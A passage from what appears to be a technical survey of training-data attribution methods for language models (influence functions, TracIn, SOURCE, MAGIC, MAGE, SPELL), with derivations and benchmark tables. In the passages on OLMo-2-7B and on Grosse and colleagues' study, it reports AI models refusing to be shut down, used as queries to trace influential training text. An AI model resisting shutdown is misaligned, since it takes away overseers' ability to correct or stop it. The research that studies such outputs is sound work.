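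STRIDE is fast and slightly outperforms its rivals in pretraining, but its correlation of 0.17 is weak. Its causal basis is also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction describes the operators as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but according to the method section, they need no retrained models. Each operator learns to predict its subset's text better, not how the model would have behaved without training on that text.

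Other tests gave mixed results. Dagli and colleagues repeated Chang and colleagues' one-extra-step test, and on the largest model a training step on STRIDE's top examples had almost the same effect as a step on random ones. They also fine-tuned a small model on 100 copies each of a few dozen mathematics problems and checked whether the methods could find the copies. STRIDE by itself found them for 32.6% of the problems, far above chance. AirRep found them for 91.9%, but it did no better on problems the model had memorized than on those it hadn't, so it was probably just matching the text.

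Dagli and colleagues also gave the openly released model OLMo-2-7B the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I will". The model continued with a defiant refusal to be shut down or silenced. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown as the most influential training text. Unless the model is retrained without this advice, nobody can tell whether the text contributed to the defiance or merely shares a word with the prompt.

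## Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a query would change if a training example were missing, without training a second model. Starting from the finished model, the method calculates how fast the query changes when the example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to removing the example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates this rate with a formula that multiplies the gradient of the query, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient of the training example.

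### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss on the n training examples. At that point the examples' gradients add up to zero, so for any given parameter, the upward pull from some examples balances the downward pull from others.

Now raise the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + ε. This adds an extra pull of (ε/n) g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. The parameters have to shift by some small amount Δ to restore the balance. A shift of Δ changes the average gradient by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The pulls cancel again when

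HΔ + (ε/n) g_i = 0, so Δ = −(ε/n) H⁻¹ g_i

The shift changes the query by q·Δ, where q is the query's gradient with respect to the parameters and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by ε gives the influence of example i:

influence of i = −(1/n) q · H⁻¹ g_i

The example's gradient, g_i, gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. Examples that the model predicts badly have larger gradients, so outliers can dominate the parameters, as Koh and Liang point out.

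The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. Curvature is high in directions where moving would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so the parameters move less in those directions. If the gradient is equally large in two directions, with a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second, the parameters move 100 times as far in the second.

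The query's gradient, q, then measures how that change in the parameters affects the behavior being studied. An example can change parameters a lot and still have no influence on a query that doesn't depend on them.

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises the query. Removing the example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted change in the query is the negative of the influence. Examples with positive influence made an answer more likely if the query is the answer's log-probability, and less likely if the query is the loss on the answer. Papers differ on the sign convention. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss.

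Koh and Liang used a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognize a particular test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those training images turned out to be harmful.

A model with p parameters has a Hessian H with p² entries, which for 8 billion parameters is far too many to store. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹q once for each query without building H, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. One way to get H⁻¹q is to start with r = q and repeatedly replace r with q + r − Hr. For a single parameter with H = 0.5 and q = 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each step needs only the product Hr, which software can estimate from a few training examples with about as much computation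 as their gradients require. This procedure, known as LiSSA, often takes thousands of steps.

### A fit to four numbers

The smallest example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best fit is the average, 5. The query is the fit itself, so q = 1.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which for the 10 is 5 − 10 = −5. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The influence of the 10 is

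−(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−5) = +1.25

The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will lower the fit by 1.25, to 3.75. Refitting to 2, 4 and 4 actually lowers it by 1.67, to 3.33.

The gap arises because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Each of the four numbers contributes a quarter of that curvature, so removing the 10 leaves only 0.75 of it and makes the actual change larger, at 1.25/0.75 = 1.67. The true response to the 10's weight is therefore curved, while the formula extrapolates in a straight line. This also explains the gap for the 1918 document in the earlier example.

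With a million numbers instead of four, the formula's error for removing one would be about one part in a million. The error is larger for groups, because in this model the formula predicts only (n − k)/n of the true shift when k of n numbers are removed. In the four-number example, it predicts that removing the 10 and one of the 4s will lower the fit by 1, but the fit actually falls by 2. The LDS would not reveal this error because it compares only rankings.

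### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has converged, the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction, and the change in weight is small. Simple models such as logistic regression, trained with a penalty on large parameters, can meet the first two conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model to recognize handwritten digits and found that the predicted effects of removing single images closely matched the actual effects.

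The standard influence-function formula requires a model trained to a minimum of the loss where the curvature is positive in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, to save compute or prevent overfitting. A network with more parameters than examples also has many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and the formula would have to divide by it. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can be negative.

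The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. A direction with no curvature then has a curvature of λ, which limits how far the parameters can move. This makes the calculation possible but also changes its result.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these violations matter. They began with networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, using networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. They removed influential examples one at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units per layer to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also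 reduced it.

These networks are tiny, and Basu and colleagues looked at only one test example for each, the one with the highest loss. But the results are worrying because poor estimates of the inverse Hessian cannot explain them. On ImageNet, their largest dataset, they found that even the effects measured by retraining could be noisy, so a researcher who finds a mismatch there can't be sure that the influence function is inaccurate.

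### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions are fairly accurate, but about something other than retraining. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes small movements from the trained ones.
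2. Damping holds the parameters close to their trained values.
3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes anything.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The four numbers illustrate the third part. Suppose training stopped at 4 instead of 5. Removing the 10 and training to convergence would move the fit from 4 to 3.33, a drop of 0.67. That combines a rise of 1 from finishing training with a drop of 1.67 from removing the 10. Only the second change is due to the missing example, so Bae and colleagues consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining in this respect.

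Across image classifiers, a small language model and several other networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that leaves them out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes what happens when someone takes the finished model and makes it worse at one example while changing as little else as possible. To compute it, they start from the trained parameters and look for new ones that minimize

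(average change in the model's predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on the chosen example) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

The first term compares the new predictions with the model's own old predictions, not with the correct answers, so the finished model counts as fully trained even if it isn't. "Bregman" refers to how this change is measured, which for squared-error loss is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term pushes up the loss on the chosen example, and the third, "proximal" term keeps the parameters close to their old values. For the four numbers, with no damping, this procedure gives 3.33, the same as refitting, because the fit had converged and there is only one best answer.

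For neural networks the two come apart. On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed random training images, one at a time, and correlated the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with three measured changes:

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
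| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures in the first two columns are noisy because only 20 images were removed per network, but their contrast with the last column is too consistent to be chance. Ranking is a harder test, and for LeNet the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the earlier results. Basu and colleagues had already retrained from the finished parameters in their flower experiments, so the different starting point can't be why the correlation fell to 0.508. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

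The PBRF is a reasonable target for some purposes, such as identifying mislabeled examples, which Bae and colleagues show it can do. In the wrong-birthday example, it would identify the documents that someone could make the finished model "unlearn" to make "15 June" less likely. A safety case would more often depend on whether a model trained without those documents would have given that date, and a high correlation with the PBRF is not evidence about that.

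### Approximating the curvature

Researchers now usually replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix, G, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add damping:

influence of i ≈ −(1/n) q · (G + λI)⁻¹ g_i

Here I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction. G is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the parameters, so it includes only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses, this curvature is never negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula with G gives the influence on the PBRF exactly. Researchers introduce approximations when they estimate G, which is as large as the original Hessian.

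**Gradient similarity** ignores curvature. It replaces the curvature matrix with the identity and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. This is quick and needs no pass over the data to estimate curvature, but it treats common and rare gradient directions alike, so an example can score highly just because its gradient resembles those of most text.

**K-FAC** assumes that different layers of the network don't interact, and it stores the curvature within each layer in compressed form. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. For a single token, each weight's gradient is one input value times the gradient at one output. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, so it can describe the block with two matrices of a million entries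 each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the block.

**EK-FAC** corrects one of K-FAC's errors. K-FAC's two small matrices define a million directions in the space of the layer's weights and give an estimate of the curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature from actual gradients, which takes a second pass over the data. It still ignores interactions between layers and between directions. Researchers disagree about whether the correction is worth the extra computation. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement and used plain K-FAC, although they applied it to compressed gradients on fairly small models. *Better Hessians Matter* favors more accurate curvature.

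The remaining methods compress the gradients first. **TRAK**, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside the LDS, uses random projection, multiplying each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers to reduce millions of entries to a few thousand. Each new entry is a random mixture of all the old ones, and dot products between gradients stay approximately the same. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes TRAK as replacing the network with a linear approximation. The problem then becomes logistic regression on the compressed gradients. Influence functions are reliable for logistic regression, and the curvature matrix is now small enough to invert. Park and colleagues also average the results over several trained models to reduce noise.

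**LoGra** makes the compression more efficient by using the same structure as K-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it compresses the inputs and the output gradients separately, then multiplies the results. If each list shrinks to 32 numbers, the compressed gradient has 1,024 entries, and LoGra never has to build the full million-entry version.

**TrackStar**, the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts in C4, also works with compressed gradients. It corrects each gradient for curvature, which it estimates from the gradients of both the training data and the queries. It then scales each corrected gradient to length 1 so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate every list. The score therefore measures how well two gradients align and no longer predicts the size of an effect.

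| Method | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The two gradients | All curvature |
| K-FAC | Curvature within each layer, from two small matrices | Interactions between layers, and between inputs and output gradients |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions, with the curvature measured along each | Interactions between layers and between directions |
| TRAK | Curvature of randomly compressed gradients | Detail lost in compression and in the linear approximation |
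| LoGra | Curvature of gradients compressed layer by layer | Detail lost in compression, and interactions between layers |
| TrackStar | Alignment of compressed gradients after a curvature correction | Detail lost in compression, and the size of the effect |

The choice of loss can matter as much as the curvature. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that the usual loss, −log p, has a gradient proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives a token in a training document a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under an alternative loss, −log(p/(1 − p)). The tokens that state a fact may therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's score once the model has learned the fact well. An exact inverse Hessian would partly compensate, because the curvature due to such tokens also shrinks, but damping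 limits this effect. TRAK starts with the alternative loss and then multiplies by a factor that mostly restores the usual one. Yu and colleagues find more of the right documents in their tests when they drop that factor.

Several recent methods try to compute the inverse Hessian more efficiently or avoid computing it. According to *LoRIF* (2026), DataInf replaces the slow iterative calculation with an explicit formula, though its experiments focused on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* does the heavy computation before any query arrives, so each new query only requires running the model forward.

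*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) drops the Hessian because the classical formula requires its inverse, which doesn't exist for deep networks. The method samples many slightly different versions of the trained model that still fit the training data fairly well. If the losses on a training example and the query tend to rise and fall together across these versions, the example has a strong influence. For a bowl-shaped loss, the method gives the classical formula, but it also works where the loss is flat. In the paper's tests, it matched the best classical approximations, and its computing requirements grew more slowly with model size. It is most efficient for a few targeted queries, where estimating the curvature in advance would take more computation than it saves.

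### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to models with tens of billions of parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million. They worked with Anthropic on four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their query was the log-probability of a response given a prompt. Some responses were simple facts, such as the first US president, while others came from an early AI assistant, including one refusing to consent to being shut down. The training examples were 512-token passages from the pretraining data.

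"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimates the curvature with EK-FAC once per model, and only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. It treats all other weights, including those in the attention layers, as fixed. For the largest models, it further simplifies the curvature within each layer.

The main remaining computation was the gradients of the training passages. Computing them for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat that work for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first was a word-overlap filter, similar to BM25, that selected 10,000 candidate passages per query. It took little compute, but it missed influential passages that shared few words with the query.

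The second shortcut was to compute each passage's gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. Full query gradients are too large to hold in memory together, so the researchers stored each layer's part as a sum of 32 simple products, with negligible error in the scores. They searched at least 10 million passages this way in most experiments. Because this is only a fraction of the corpus, they expect to have missed passages more influential than the ones they found.

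Because retraining was not feasible, Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster over several queries. Gradient similarity was less accurate, and on the language model its top passages had no noticeable relationship with the query. Nobody checked the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model this way, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the PBRF describes what happens in training.

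The most influential passages changed with the size of the model. When the assistant refused to be shut down, the smallest model's top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. The largest model's top passages included a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal asks its crew for reasons to leave, and another in which a man dying of thirst in the desert faces a snake. When the assistant described how a superintelligent agent would make paperclips, one of the smallest model's top passages was just the word "paper" repeated many times, while almost all of the largest model's were about the dangers of powerful AI.

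Arithmetic showed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's influential passages included one about a lawsuit over clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's influential passages contained worked calculations. Simple facts were an exception, since even the smallest model's most influential passages often contained the answer.

These examples depend partly on selection. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real influence. Some of the passages they present ranked third or fourth in influence.

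A more objective test started with the English passages that had the most influence on two English queries and measured their influence on the same queries translated into Korean and Turkish. This influence was close to zero for the smallest model and grew steadily with model size. This supports the view that larger models generalize more abstractly, because the English passages share almost no words with the translated queries.

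The results cover only pretraining. The assistant that wrote the responses was a larger, fine-tuned model, so the passages may help explain how such a response became possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential passages mentioned the office first and George Washington afterwards. Grosse and colleagues then wrote test passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Passages that gave his name before his office had much less influence than passages in the opposite order. Deleting the office from the name-first passages made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered for translation. When a passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations was rewritten with the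 Mandarin first, its influence on an English-to-Mandarin query fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes names it has read in its lower layers and names it is about to predict in its upper layers, so learning one doesn't directly update the other. They also warn that the effect may come from influence functions, which describe only small changes around the final parameters, rather than from training itself. A passage that says "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" could score close to zero even if it helped the model learn the fact earlier in training.

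## Following influence back through the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives a training example the same score whether the example was used early or late in training. But the timing matters, because later updates can partly overwrite what the model learned from an early example.

The three documents that date an event to 1912, 1912 and 1918 can illustrate this, if the model trains on them one at a time instead of averaging them. Suppose the answer starts at 1900 and each training step moves it halfway to the date in the next document. (This is gradient descent on half the squared distance, with a learning rate of 0.5.) If the 1918 document comes last, the answer moves to 1906, then 1909, then 1913.5, and removing that document would lower the final answer by 4.5 years. If the 1918 document comes first, the final answer is 1911.25, and removing it would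 lower the answer by only 2.25 years, because each of the two later steps halves its effect.

### Influence that changes during training

An example can also help a network at one stage of training and hurt it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network that learned the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog improved the network's predictions about the sparrow. Once the network began separating mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short part of training had the largest effect at the point where the researchers had estimated the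 example's influence to be highest.

A study of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, used the Bayesian influence function to estimate how much individual tokens influence each other. Some tokens belong to repeated sequences, which a model can predict by copying what came next the last time. The influence between these tokens began to change after about 128 training steps, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this soon reversed.

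The Pythia influence scores are estimates that nobody checked by retraining. But Lee and colleagues found causal evidence that timing matters in language models too. Giving repeated sequences extra weight just as a model began to develop the copying mechanism sped up the mechanism's development much more than doing so earlier.

### TracIn: crediting each step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks the query's loss during training. Each time training uses an example, TracIn credits that example with the resulting drop in the query's loss. If training uses one example at a time, the credits add up to the total drop in the query's loss over the whole run.

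The same bookkeeping works with the model's answer as the query. For the three documents, with 1918 last, it gives:

| Document | Answer after the step | Credit for the step | Drop in the final answer if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1912 | 1906 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Second 1912 | 1909 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1918 | 1913.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Like Shapley values, the credits add up to the whole change in the answer, which is 13.5 years here. But the first document gets the most credit even though removing it changes the final answer by only 1.5 years, because TracIn doesn't account for how later steps change that document's contribution.

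Garima and colleagues argue that removal is the worse standard when the training data contains copies of a document, because the remaining copies make up for the one removed. This is a fair criticism of leave-one-out effects, but an investigator still can't use TracIn's credits to find out what the model would have done without a document.

Measuring the loss after every step would require choosing the queries before training. Garima and colleagues therefore estimate each change by multiplying the learning rate by the dot product of two gradients, the example's and the query's. On a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. The practical version, TracInCP, calculates these products only at saved checkpoints:

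TracInCP score = sum over checkpoints of η × (example's gradient · query's gradient)

TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when the model saw it. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, two identical examples therefore get the same score, while the ideal version would almost certainly score them differently, like the 6 and 3 in the table. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement, since another training run would use a different order. Ignoring the order does help predict the average run, but it discards information about the run that produced a particular deployed model.

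To test TracInCP, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of TracInCP's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, although both methods used only the network's last layer. The mislabeled images found varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one.

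Finding wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing data. Adding up scores over the training run can also hide an example's role. Lee and colleagues warn that an example's contributions may cancel if it helps early and harms later.

### SOURCE: approximating stretches of training

To predict the effect of a removal, a method has to follow each example's contribution through the rest of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start from an exact way of doing this. Suppose that training uses an example at step k, where its gradient is g_k. In plain gradient descent, giving the example slightly more weight at that step shifts the final parameters, per unit of weight, by

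−η_k × (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) × g_k

where T is the number of steps and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. Each bracket describes what one later step does to the shift. In the example with the dates, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step multiplies the shift by 0.5. In a network, later training tends to erase shifts in directions of high curvature and preserve those in flat directions.

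This calculation, called unrolled differentiation, needs the parameters from every training step. As far as Bae and colleagues knew, the largest model anyone had applied it to without approximation had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Most of their experiments used three segments and six checkpoints.

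For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ, SOURCE uses two formulas:

- the fraction of an earlier shift that survives the segment is e^(−ηKσ)
- the average gradient within the segment produces a shift in proportion to (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

With a learning rate of 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 1 almost disappears after 100 steps, while about 90% of a shift in a direction with curvature 0.01 remains.

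The second formula also explains why damping works in influence functions. At high curvature it approaches 1/σ, the value given by the inverse Hessian. In flat directions it approaches ηK, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in K steps. Adding a damping term of λ = 1/(ηK) to the curvature has roughly the same effect. A damped influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping represents the limited length of training.

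Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions across the main tasks. Its advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. When the researchers stopped training after three passes over the data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn.

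Bae and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then another, and traced the final behavior back to the first dataset. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so the researchers had to pool the datasets to use them, while SOURCE could give each stage its own segment. Language models go through a similar sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, but these tests used small image classifiers.

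### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the influence that SOURCE approximates, but for one specific model, with all randomness fixed. Repeating a perfect single-run method with different random seeds would also give the average over many runs. But a method can predict that average perfectly and still be wrong about a particular model.

Let s_t be the state of training before step t, including the parameters and any running statistics the optimizer keeps. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the weighted gradients of the examples in the batch. The query is φ(s_T), measured on the final state.

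MAGIC works backward from the query. At each step it keeps a list, Δ_t, of how much the query would change per unit change in each number in s_t:

```
Δ_T = gradient of φ at s_T
for t = T−1, T−2, ..., 0:
    β_t = Δ_{t+1} · ∂s_{t+1}/∂w     (with s_t held fixed)
    Δ_t = Δ_{t+1} · ∂s_{t+1}/∂s_t
influence scores = β_0 + β_1 + ... + β_{T−1}
```

The list β_t contains each example's contribution through step t alone, which is zero for examples outside that step's batch. The result is a metagradient, the derivative of a query with respect to a training choice, here the weight of each example.

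For plain gradient descent, the two lines inside the loop become

β_t for example i = −η_t × Δ_{t+1} · (gradient of example i at step t)

Δ_t = Δ_{t+1} − η_t H_t Δ_{t+1}

In the example with three dates, the query is the answer itself, so Δ_3 = 1. The last step used the 1918 document when the answer was 1909, which gives −0.5 × 1 × (1909 − 1918) = 4.5. Moving back one step halves Δ to 0.5, so the second 1912 document gets −0.5 × 0.5 × (1906 − 1912) = 1.5. Moving back again halves Δ to 0.25, so the first 1912 document gets −0.5 × 0.25 × (1900 − 1912) = 1.5. These values are exactly the effects of removing each document.

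The backward pass needs the states from every training step, in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. An earlier algorithm, REPLAY, solves this by saving a small number of states and rerunning stretches of training to recover the rest. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one query, but takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

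MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their scores and subtracting the total from the current value of the query. Ilyas and Engstrom tested such predictions by deleting random sets of examples and retraining with all the randomness fixed. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS with 1% of the images deleted was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on around 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 for this model, and the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

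The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict the average model rather than a specific one. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, while the other methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom saw the LDS fall as they increased the share of deleted data to 20%. Chen and colleagues, who reran MAGIC on their own version of ResNet-9, measured an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. On a small language model, however, they found no decline over that range. The decline comes from extrapolating in a straight line, which causes errors even when the derivative is exact. In the example with the dates, MAGIC predicts that removing both 1912 documents will lower the answer by 3 years,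 but the actual drop is 4.5.

All of these language-model tests started with a pretrained model and traced the influence of fine-tuning data. MAGIC treated the pretrained parameters as a fixed starting point. The results therefore show that an investigator can trace behavior to fine-tuning examples in models of this size, but they don't show whether it can be traced to the much larger body of pretraining text.

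### Smoothness, and the data that warming up leaves out

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in example weights cause only small changes in influence scores. If raising an example's weight by 1% changes the query by some amount, raising it by 2% should change the query by about twice as much. When training isn't smooth, the effect can vary unpredictably with the weight, so the derivative at the current example weights may be correct but useless for predicting the effect of removing an example.

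Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that developers can often find a smooth variant, though this may take work. For Gemma-2B, they added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to keep the metagradients from growing too large. A developer would have to make such changes before training, so MAGIC may not work on a model already trained in the usual way.

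A simpler workaround is to train the model normally for a few hundred steps and start the tracing from there. Ilyas and Engstrom found that this is enough to make the rest of training smooth. But MAGIC then treats the parameters at that point as fixed, so it doesn't measure the influence of the data that produced them. If training uses a document both before and after that point, MAGIC measures only the influence of the later uses.

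A few hundred steps may be important even though they are a tiny part of a long run. Lee and colleagues saw the influence between tokens in repeated sequences begin to change after only 128 steps in Pythia. If a model starts to develop an ability during the warm-up, MAGIC can't trace that start to any document.

### MAGE and SPELL: sharing backward passes

Someone auditing a model will usually have many queries, and MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that share passes between queries. Both rely on differentiation being linear. If a backward pass starts from the sum of two queries' gradients, it returns the sum of their influence scores, and the same holds for any weighted mixture.

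With 500 queries and a budget of 50 passes, Chen and colleagues measure 50 mixtures and approximate each query's scores as the best available combination of the results. To find this combination, they run an extra forward calculation after each backward pass. The approximation works well when many queries depend on the training data in similar ways.

The two methods use different mixtures. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error in the scores, so it favors queries with large gradients. SPELL is designed to achieve a high average LDS, which counts every query equally, so it adjusts the mixtures to keep queries with large scores from dominating.

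Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a language model with 92 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These are the results for 500 queries with 1% of the passages removed:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS | Error relative to the size of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 50 of the queries unmixed | 50 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
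| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 | – |

SPELL makes better use of a limited budget than the alternatives, but even with a fifth of the passes it loses much of MAGIC's accuracy. MAGE's advantage is smaller still, since principal component analysis, a standard technique, had an error of 0.71 with 50 passes. The methods could help an auditor screen hundreds of queries for those that deserve attention. A query that a safety case depends on would justify the compute for its own full backward pass.

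### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines why methods that follow the training run make mistakes. To get a reference answer, the researchers leave an example out of a single training step, repeat the rest of the run unchanged, and measure the effect on the final model's loss. This test is narrower than ordinary leave-one-out retraining, which removes the example from the whole run.

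The first problem they identified is that many of these methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers nearly always train modern models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW carries momentum over from earlier steps and scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Deng and colleagues worked out the corresponding formula for AdamW and compared the two versions by their rank correlation with the measured effects:

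| Model and training | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Most of the remaining error came from extrapolating in a straight line. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training, because each later step adds some error. The new formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly for batches near the end of training, but less reliably for earlier ones.

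Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of this error that doesn't require retraining. On small image classifiers, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use it to flag influence scores that are probably unreliable.

They did not test MAGIC. It avoids the first problem because it differentiates the actual optimizer, including Adam's running averages, but it still extrapolates linearly. Its much higher scores are also for a different task, predicting the combined effect of random groups of examples rather than ranking single examples. Errors from linear extrapolation are likely to be worst in pretraining, which combines higher learning rates with far more steps than fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown that MAGIC remains accurate there.

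## Searching the training data for matching text

Searching the corpus for text that resembles the output takes much less computation than methods that analyze the training process. The search needs no gradients and often doesn't need the model at all. However, the matching text may or may not have helped cause the output.

### Word overlap and internal representations

BM25, the ranking that Chang and colleagues used as a baseline for tracing facts, comes from research on search engines. It gives a document points for each word of the query that the document contains:

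BM25 score = sum over query words of rarity × c / (c + k × (1 − b + b × length/average length))

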